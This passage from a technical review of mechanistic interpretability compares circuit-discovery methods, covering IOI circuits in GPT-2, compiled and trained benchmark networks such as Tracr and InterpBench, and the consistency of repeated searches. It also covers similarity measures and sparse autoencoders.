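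This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-Inhibition Heads mainly pass on a name's position. It also means a search over whole heads could return the same circuit for both orders without showing that one of its main heads responds to different information for each. The labels are weaker evidence, because one language model wrote them and another judged them.

Franco and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits again grouped first by name order, and within each order by language. The model used many of the same heads in every language, but those heads often received different signals. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits, and the correlation between grammatical distance and circuit distance was 0.83. Four languages make only six pairs, though, and Franco and colleagues call the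 result suggestive.

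## Tests on small networks whose mechanism can be checked

Researchers often judge a search by how much of the published IOI circuit it finds, but nobody knows whether that circuit is correct. Wang and colleagues, who published it, found gaps in it. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched GPT-2 small's components one at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts. Patching a component in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. A firmer test needs a network whose circuit is known in advance, or one so small that a computer can list every candidate circuit.

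### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformer weights without training. RASP is a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

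One of their programs outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP block first writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. An attention head then attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, so it outputs the average of these values, which is the fraction.

To build this network, Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and works out every value each variable could take. It translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-made heads and MLP blocks, and assigns the results to layers. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. The stream in this example has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two variables. The first attention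 layer and the last MLP block do nothing, and are there only because a transformer alternates attention layers with MLP blocks.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on this program and on one that reverses a list. It recovered both circuits exactly, as ACDC had. Both searches replaced activations with zeros. ACDC had worked badly with activations from altered inputs, probably because some edges carry information about positions, which is the same in the original and altered inputs. Replacing the activation on such an edge changes nothing, so the edge looks useless even if the program needs it.

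Zero ablation works unusually well on compiled networks because most of their weights and activations are already zero, so zeroing a component outside the circuit usually has no effect. Compiled networks also have no superposition or layer normalisation. A search that works on them could still fail on a trained network, where most components have nonzero output on every input and features share directions.

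### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues made more natural test cases by training new transformers to follow compiled circuits. They matched each component of the circuit to a component of the new network, then trained the network with three penalties. The first is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For the second, both models run on an input b, but one component of the compiled model and its match in the new network have their outputs replaced with those from another input, s. The new network is penalized for any difference between the two models' answers. The third penalizes the new network if patching a component that has no match in the circuit makes its answer for b wrong.

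Without the last penalty, components outside the circuit could affect the output unnoticed. Suppose a network should output 3x + 2. Component A, the matched one, writes exactly that, while B adds x and C subtracts x. B and C cancel, so the answer is always right, and patching A always has the right effect. But patching B alone makes the answer wrong, even though B should be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found components like B in networks they had trained without this penalty.

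InterpBench has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. For one program, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the distribution of weights in an MLP matrix was from that of an ordinary trained network. The KL divergence was 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the compiled one. Circuits also seem harder to find in the InterpBench models, since ACDC ranked edges at least as well in the compiled version as in the InterpBench version on all but five tasks.

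They ran five searches on 16 of the models and measured how well each ranked the circuit's edges above the rest. Two of the searches were versions of subnetwork probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep in one version and which edges in the other. They didn't include Edge Pruning, but the edge version of SP works similarly. The table shows how often ACDC would score higher than each of the other methods if you picked a model at random for each method, counting ties as half.

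| Compared with | ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| SP on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| SP on edges | 54% | 0.03 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and SP on edges did about equally well, and EAP did much worse. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models until they passed every check. Small gradients would hurt EAP more than EAP-IG, which doesn't rely on the gradient at a single point.

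Even a correct circuit can fail an ordinary faithfulness test. Gupta and colleagues replaced every component outside the known circuits with its average output. On the task of computing the fraction of "x" tokens, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Training had patched unmatched components only one at a time, so the networks had not been trained to work with all of them replaced. For 69 later models, they patched about half of the unmatched components at once, partly to make backups less likely.

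### Listing every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if one could try them all. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on all the validation data.

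They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could represent. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if only activations above 1.5 do. Choices like this multiply from layer to layer, though each neuron's gate must be consistent with those before it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

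Méloux and colleagues' other search started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that might represent its steps, much as DAS looks for directions. Many algorithms compute exclusive or, such as "either but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tried two and found 159 ways to match steps to neurons so that every patch had the predicted effect. These included matches for both algorithms, so even a perfect score on this test doesn't identify which algorithm the network uses.

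The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches in the search that began with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

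These totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm as two explanations when it appears in two different sets of neurons. Exclusive or also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a circuit has very little behaviour to reproduce. When they trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many more tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can list the candidates in a model that large to check.

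### Features that take up little of the vector

Researchers can also test vector methods against a known answer by deciding in advance which features a network must compute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews such experiments. In one, a network of fully connected layers received a list of binary values and was trained to compute two yes-or-no features of it, one a linear function of the inputs and the other a highly non-linear function. It learned to do both perfectly on new inputs.

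The last hidden layer encoded both answers, and the output layer extracted each with the same kind of linear classifier. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard one only about 5%. Most neurons responded to the easy feature, and even those that encoded the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

Suppose a network represents the easy feature as √10 or −√10 on one axis and the hard feature as 1 or −1 on another, which gives the same tenfold difference in variance. If the two features are independent and balanced, the network's CKA is 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues describe the same pattern with representational similarity analysis, which compares how two networks arrange pairs of inputs. Networks that had learned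 both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. In another comparison, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

Part of the cause is that networks usually learn simple features first, and these come to dominate the vector. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a non-linear feature in more than one way. For example, two networks can draw the boundaries for XOR in different places, and no transformation fully converts one set of vectors into the other. Similar biases appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and more common features also had an advantage.

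The bias probably affects SAE dictionaries too, because training penalises an SAE both for errors in rebuilding the vector and for each feature it uses. In the example with √10, leaving out the easy feature adds 10 to the squared error, and leaving out the hard one adds only 1. If the penalty for using a feature is 2, the sum of error and penalty is lower without the hard feature, even though the network needs it for half of its answers. A penalty below 1 would keep both features. This argument rests on how SAEs are trained, and the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review did not test it.

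Scores that include a gradient can correct for the difference in size. For the answers to both questions to be equally confident, the output layer's weight for the hard feature must be √10 times its weight for the easy one. In EAP's score, this larger weight cancels the smaller change, so both features rank equally. Information flow routes, which ignore the gradient, would rank the easy feature much higher.

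### Networks with known groupings

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks they trained under known conditions. The networks process graphs, text or images, and not all of them are small (the largest has 1.7 billion parameters).

Three of the six tests use groups of five networks. A good measure should score two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. In one test, the groups learned from labels that were correct, partly random or entirely random. In another, the training data contained a shortcut, an artificial feature that predicted the label more reliably for some groups than for others. The third varied how much the training data had been altered to make the networks more robust. A fourth test checks whether a measure scores nearby layers of one network as more similar than distant ones. The remaining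 two compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' accuracy and predictions.

The table gives results for a language model (BERT) and an image classifier (ResNet18). The score is the area under the precision–recall curve for labels and shortcuts, and a rank correlation for layers. A perfect score is 1.

| Measure | Labels, BERT | Labels, ResNet18 | Shortcuts, BERT | Shortcuts, ResNet18 | Layers, BERT | Layers, ResNet18 |
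|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

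No measure did best on every test. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The shortcut results matter most for finding circuits, because they show whether a measure can distinguish networks that rely on different features. Many measures did this perfectly for ResNet18, but none of the 24 scored above 0.64 for BERT.

Some of the low scores may not reflect flaws in the measures. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks trained the same way can behave identically but work differently inside, as can happen with exclusive or. The benchmark would then penalize a measure for correctly scoring them as different.

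### Lesions of units and of subspaces

A set of directions can separate two tasks that share every neuron, even in a small network where neurons are a natural choice of node. Suppose one task uses a number a, another uses b, and two neurons have activations a + b and a − b. Setting either neuron to zero damages both tasks. Subtracting the average of the two activations from each one removes a and leaves b and −b, which damages only the first task.

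Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this arrangement in recurrent networks, which update one hidden vector at every time step. The networks had learned 11 tasks from cognitive science, including responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. For these two tasks, Saha and colleagues trained a matrix that divided the hidden vector into a part for each task and a remainder. They then set one part to zero at every time step and measured performance on both tasks.

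The result was scored with an index that is high if each lesion harms only its own task. In networks whose neurons used the tanh function, removing groups of neurons scored 0.00. Rotating the axes first raised the score to 0.37, and also allowing axes that weren't at right angles raised it to 0.47. In networks that used the softplus function, even removing groups of neurons scored 0.59. Rotating the axes raised this to 0.73, and also allowing axes that weren't at right angles gave 0.70.

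A search that used neurons as nodes in the tanh networks would therefore tend to mix the two tasks. The result also weakens Arora, Wu and colleagues' argument for using neurons as nodes in Llama. Tanh acts on each neuron separately, as Llama's non-linear function does, yet the neurons in these networks did not separate into one group for each task.

The separation was still partial, and Saha and colleagues needed to know the tasks in order to train the matrix. They also report separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. But in those models they checked which inputs had similar vectors in each subspace instead of lesioning the subspace, so the evidence that the models use those subspaces is weaker.

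### What the small networks predict about large ones

EAP did badly on the small models in InterpBench, but its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's on most of the tasks that Mueller and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small and Llama. This is a counterexample to Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that a search that can't find the circuits in those small models won't find faithful ones in large language models.

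Success on InterpBench is also weak evidence about large models, because each InterpBench model performs only one task, using only a few components. In its IOI model, patching a typical component of the circuit changed the answer 99% of the time, compared with 2.8% in GPT-2 small. Tests on these models can show that a search recovers a circuit when one clearly exists, but not how well it would work when a task is spread over many components that also do other work.

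In the vector experiments, Klabunde and colleagues knew how they had trained each network, and the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review fixed which features a network had to compute. Neither design specifies which components compute them, so neither can test whether comparing vectors finds a circuit. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because their models have too few features for a meaningful test. They propose training networks whose known circuits have subspaces as nodes instead of whole heads. Researchers could then test DAS and sparse autoencoders in the same way as ACDC.

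## Repeated searches and the question of when two circuits are the same

Running a circuit search twice on the same model and task usually gives two different lists of edges. The lists may describe two mechanisms or be incomplete descriptions of one. Makou and colleagues tried to find out which by comparing the same circuits by their edges, behaviour and activations.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

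They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, from low to very high, based on the model's training text. A control condition samples words in proportion to their frequency.

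Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times for each of these five conditions and with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits. Edges outside a circuit received activations from an altered prompt, in which random words replaced the repeated five. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's edges from the model always left accuracy below 0.5%. The 70M model's results are harder to interpret because it gets only 30% to 67% of prompts right before ablation.

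Pairs of circuits were compared by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% |
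| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% |

Most of the variation between circuits comes from the search and not from the words, since two searches on the same band in Pythia-1.4B overlap by only 0.385. The last column on its own could therefore be misread as evidence that larger models have separate machinery for rare and common words. The effect of the band is small but real, since the confidence intervals for the gap between the two overlap scores exclude zero in all five models. Circuits for rare words were also slightly larger in the four largest models.

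### Running each circuit on the other bands

If the bands used different mechanisms, a circuit found for one should do badly on the others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the other bands. The difference was 2 or 3 percentage points in every model. EAP-IG chose quite different edges from ACDC, but its circuits never did more than 4.6 points better on their own band than on the others.

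The scores behind these averages were asymmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the larger circuits contain most of the smaller ones' edges. Their explanation fits what they found when they repeated the work on subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

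They also sorted the edges of the copying circuits by how many conditions they appeared in. Edges found in all five conditions gave only 12% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in all models above 70M. Edges found in only one condition scored 0% alone, and about nine in ten of them appeared in only one of that condition's three searches.

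One of their other tests is less convincing. They added each band's "band-specific" edges, defined as those found in only one condition, to the edges common to all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. But 0.756 is also the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and the gain on the band itself equals that gap in all five models. Elsewhere they report that edges found in only one condition do almost nothing to close the gap. So the test seems to have added all of a band's remaining edges, including many that other bands share and that would be expected to transfer. Running whole circuits on other bands avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the edges are classified.

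The small advantage on a circuit's own band may also be more than an artefact. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their use of altered prompts, because it disappears when they replace activations with zeros. But with zeros, the three largest models perform close to chance, so there is almost no accuracy to compare. With average activations, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than with altered prompts, though not statistically significant. The results rule out important separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but not a slight specialisation.

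### Comparing the activations

Makou and colleagues then used CKA to measure how closely the residual stream of a model restricted to a circuit matched that of the intact model on the same prompts. The median CKA was at least 0.93 in every model, and at least 0.98 in models up to 1B parameters. The neurons' preferences for particular bands also stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 in the four larger models.

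These comparisons each measure a circuit against the model it came from, not against another circuit. If every circuit is close to the same model, the circuits are probably close to each other. But the small networks P, R and T showed that two networks can have a high CKA and compute different functions, or a low CKA and compute the same one.

In another test, which didn't use the circuits, Makou and colleagues ran the intact model on a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. If the bands represent the target word in the same form, the model should give the other prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the models above 70M. The success rate for swaps between bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for swaps within a band.

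This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it first appears. The best layer was the last one in three of the five models, and the 14th of 16 and 22nd of 24 in the other two. By then, the vector at the last position contains nearly everything that determines the output, so copying it transfers the answer regardless of how the model computed it. The success rates were about the same as the models' ordinary accuracy, as expected if the swaps were transferring answers. Swaps between bands in earlier layers, while the copying heads are still working, would be better evidence about the mechanism, but the published sweep across layers uses pairs from the same band.

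Makou and colleagues also compared the bands' activations using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits as if that layer were the last. The prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61% to 72% for common words. The delay for rare words grew from about 6% of the network's depth in the 70M model to 29% in Pythia-1.4B. The circuits had almost the same delay as the full models. Word frequency therefore changes the depth at which the model reaches its answer, which a list of edges cannot show.

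### A network with two routes

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference that existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

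Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three of four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. Makou and colleagues ran the same search on these six models because they clearly had two routes.

Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. Circuit size alone would give an overlap of 0.141. A circuit for one rule scored 0.577 on the other rule, and guessing between the two rules' answers would score about 0.5. Edges specific to one rule didn't help on the other. The search and the transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to separate, and the control doesn't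 show that the test could separate them.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole nodes

Many studies test a circuit with all of its nodes' outgoing edges, which can make a poor circuit look good. Pythia-1.4B's graph has 80,581 edges and 409 nodes with outgoing edges, so this kind of test includes about 197 edges per selected node on average.

When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, those edges scored 12%. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same nodes raised the score by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. In the 70M model, the rise was 22 points. Keeping the extra edges inflates the score this much because the common edges are an incomplete circuit. ACDC's full circuits for Pythia-1.4B already scored 88% with only their own edges, so their scores had much less room to rise.

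Keeping whole nodes would also have hidden the disagreement between searches, because two circuits that connect the same heads differently become identical once every outgoing edge is restored. Testing nodes can help identify which heads matter, but it can't support claims about how information moves between them.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Makou and colleagues found variation in their circuits without looking for it, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for circuits that were as different as possible. Chen and colleagues call a subgraph a "sheaf" if it performs a task by itself, with every other edge set to zero. When a circuit is tested with altered prompts, the excluded edges still carry ordinary activations, which contain information such as where a name occurs in the sentence, but a sheaf has to perform the task without the information from those edges.

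Like Edge Pruning, their method learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. It rewards a subgraph for giving the right answers and for having few edges, and it also rewards failure by the rest of the network once the subgraph is gone. After finding one sheaf, Chen and colleagues search again with a penalty on edges they have already used:

(1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the earlier sheaf

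Here |E| is the number of edges in the graph, and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability that the new sheaf keeps edge e.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both scored the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Eight other tasks gave overlaps of 5% to 11%. Without the penalty, two IOI searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, so the penalty accounts for much of the difference. The number of edges common to every search also falls as more searches are run. Twenty unpenalised searches on IOI shared 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared at least once.

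The overlap is much higher for nodes. The two sheaves shared 64.2% of their combined nodes, so they largely connect the same heads and MLP blocks in different ways.

Repeated searches tend to find more similar circuits when they must reproduce more of the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with several random seeds. When they trained it to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.34. When they trained it only to choose the right name, the figure was 0.064. A subgraph that only has to rank "Mary" above "John" doesn't have to reproduce most of what the model does. Similarly, the exhaustive searches of toy networks found fewer explanations when the network had to compute several functions.

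### Whether the intact network uses these circuits

Chen and colleagues say that such alternatives are active during normal operation and are not merely backups, but their own ablations give reason to doubt this. If both sheaves were independent routes to the answer, removing one should leave the other working. Yet removing the 1,158 edges of one sheaf cut accuracy to 46.2%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the other sheaf's edges remained. The method rewards sheaves whose removal causes this failure, so it may have chosen shared edges that both sheaves need. Either way, the second sheaf works when everything else is set to zero, but not when only the first sheaf's edges are removed from the network.

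A much smaller circuit raises the same doubt. Chen and colleagues searched the edges common to many IOI sheaves for the smallest working subgraph and found one with three edges that gave 86.7% accuracy by itself. It runs from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, then to the value of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, its query and key receive no input, so it cannot attend selectively and probably gives every position about the same weight. Because "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" about twice as much, which is enough to leave "Mary" with the higher score. In the intact model, the same head attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer. If this account is correct, the circuit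 solves the task differently from the intact model.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy above 99.7%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The drop to 31% is puzzling, though, because the edges form a chain and removing one already breaks it.

Removing all three edges from the IOI sheaves already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%. New searches that excluded the three edges found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on mixed IOI prompts, but separate searches for each order of the names found good circuits without them. This may be because the two orders use different mechanisms, as the prompt families found with ACC++ suggest. But each order is also an easier task on its own, because when the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed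 by choosing the first name without detecting that the other one repeats.

### The superposition argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a task should have many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit gap, different sets of edges can have the same total effect. For example, two edges that add 3 and 1 have the same effect as two other edges that add 2 each. They call this adding of contributions "linear superposition", which is different from the superposition in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

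Their proof counts circuits. Take all the circuits with s edges, and record each one's effect on D logits, where D is the number of logits per prompt times the number of prompts. If no edge changes any logit by more than B, and effects are rounded to steps of size δ, there are at most

(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

possible results. With more circuits than results, at least two circuits must give the same result, so their effects differ by at most δ on every logit. With enough circuits for each result, some pair must also have little overlap. A difference that is small compared with the gap between the top two logits doesn't change the answer.

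The proof's guarantee is limited because the number of possible results grows very quickly with D. The proof counts one removable term for each head and MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small. Even if B were no larger than δ, it would guarantee that two circuits agree only when the comparison covers at most about 20 logits, such as those for two names on ten prompts. Counting circuits of 1,000 edges drawn from all 32,491 raises this limit to nearly 600 logits.

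The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. To conclude that they match the full model, the proof assumes that removing the other edges barely changes the logits and that the effects of edges add up. The second assumption is doubtful when a search removes 96% of the edges. The argument makes alternative circuits plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

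### Consistency and specificity

A search may find a circuit reliably even if the circuit is not specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured both reliability and specificity on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every node with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the nodes kept for at least half of its examples.

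When the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, the task circuit covered 88.6% of the circuit for a typical example. When the nodes were individual MLP neurons, it covered only 3.9%. But the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani set each task's circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more for heads and MLP blocks, but by 29.4 points more for neurons. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy.

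The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were alike partly because nearly all of them included the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Setting so many blocks to zero could ruin performance on almost any task, which would make differences between the circuits hard to detect. But random sets with the same mix of heads and blocks usually did less damage, so the selected components do matter, even though they don't distinguish addition from answering science questions.

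Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoder features as nodes. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so finer nodes did not achieve both specificity and consistency.

### Datasets that hide several mechanisms

Low consistency could also mean that a model handles some examples of a task differently from others. A standard search averages over all the examples and returns one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether good faithfulness would reveal such a mixture. Their dataset was half addition problems and half questions about which item is in which box. They kept the 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that EAP-IG ranked highest.

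| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit matched or outperformed each task's own circuit on that task. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. It had combined two mechanisms, which was not detectable from its faithfulness.

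Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI, by changing syntax, complexity or subject matter. They tested each variant's circuit on the other variant in 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

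This complements Makou and colleagues' results. Changing the frequency of the words left the circuits interchangeable, but changing the form of the question often did not. The result also shows that transfer tests can fail in ordinary pretrained models, which Makou and colleagues couldn't establish with their small control networks.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before the search. They record the edge scores for each example, cluster examples with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. The circuits differed in which examples they were faithful to. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is sensible because similar edge scores could also reflect similar wording.

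### What overlap and activations can miss

The four studies give overlap scores for pairs of circuits that do the same work and for pairs that don't.

| Pair of circuits | Nodes or edges | Overlap | Same work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two IOI sheaves, Chen and colleagues | edges | 0.04 | yes, in isolation |
| Copying and memorised table, Makou and colleagues | edges | 0.21 | no |
| One task, EAP-IG and RelP, Li and Subramani | nodes | 0.23 | same task |
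| Two frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B, Makou and colleagues | edges | 0.37 | yes |
| Variants with no transfer, Rai and colleagues | edges | 0.45 | no |
| Variants with transfer both ways, Rai and colleagues | edges | 0.54 | yes |
| Two tasks, both EAP-IG, Li and Subramani | nodes | 0.56 | different tasks |

These figures come from circuits of different sizes, and nodes overlap more easily than edges, so small differences between rows mean little. But no overlap cut-off would separate the pairs that transfer from those that don't. Circuits for different frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B performed each other's tasks despite overlapping less than variants that failed to transfer in either direction. Graphs can differ even when the behaviour and activations show no difference, because a search has to choose among interchangeable edges.

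Comparing activations can lead to the opposite error, of judging two different circuits to be the same. Networks P and Q had identical final streams, but their components divided the work differently. Makou and colleagues' two-rule networks would be a good place to look for this error in trained models. Both routes have to end in a vector that the same output matrix can convert into the answer, so swapping the last position's vector at the final layer would move the answer from one route to the other, and the routes would look interchangeable. Makou and colleagues report overlap and transfer for those networks, but not CKA or swaps, so it is unknown whether activation tests would have detected the two routes. Swaps in earlier layers, or separate recordings of what the heads and the MLP blocks write, would be more likely to detect them.

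## Which human-readable features each approach recovers

How hard it is to work out what the parts of a circuit represent depends mostly on the choice of nodes.

### Heads, blocks and raw vectors

Some heads in the IOI circuit have a function that fits in one phrase, such as "copies the name it attends to", but that phrase only describes what the head does on IOI prompts. *Circuit Tracing* argues for smaller nodes because large components do many unrelated things across ordinary text. Franco and colleagues found that even on IOI prompts, Name Mover Head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. MLP blocks are even harder to interpret. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, so knowing that a block matters to a task reveals little about what it adds.

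A raw layer vector is not human-readable. At the token "to", GPT-2 small's residual stream is a list of 768 numbers. To read the vector, a researcher has to split it into features. There are many ways to do this, and the vector alone does not determine which is right. For example, the vector (3, 4) could be 3 units of a feature with direction (1, 0) plus 4 units of a feature with direction (0, 1), or it could be 5 units of a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8).

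### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) chooses between such answers by preferring fewer and smaller feature activations. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each vᵢ is a feature's direction, with length 1, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The vector b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. An encoder computes each fᵢ as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained their SAEs to minimise

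‖ε‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

with λ = 0.1. Both ways of splitting (3, 4) reproduce it exactly, but the first has a penalty of 0.7 and the second a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. With one feature, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at an activation of 4.95, not 5. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, avoids this by penalising the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Each SAE's encoder leaves an activation unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

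Marks and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, whose vectors have 512 numbers. On a typical token, 54 to 108 of these features were active in the residual stream, depending on the layer, and together they explained 85% to 96% of the variance.

Features are unlabeled after training, so a person or a language model labels each one, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it promotes. Marks and colleagues had people rate how interpretable features and neurons were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

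| What people rated | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 most important for subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 most important for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to read. The raters also tended to describe topics such as politics and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

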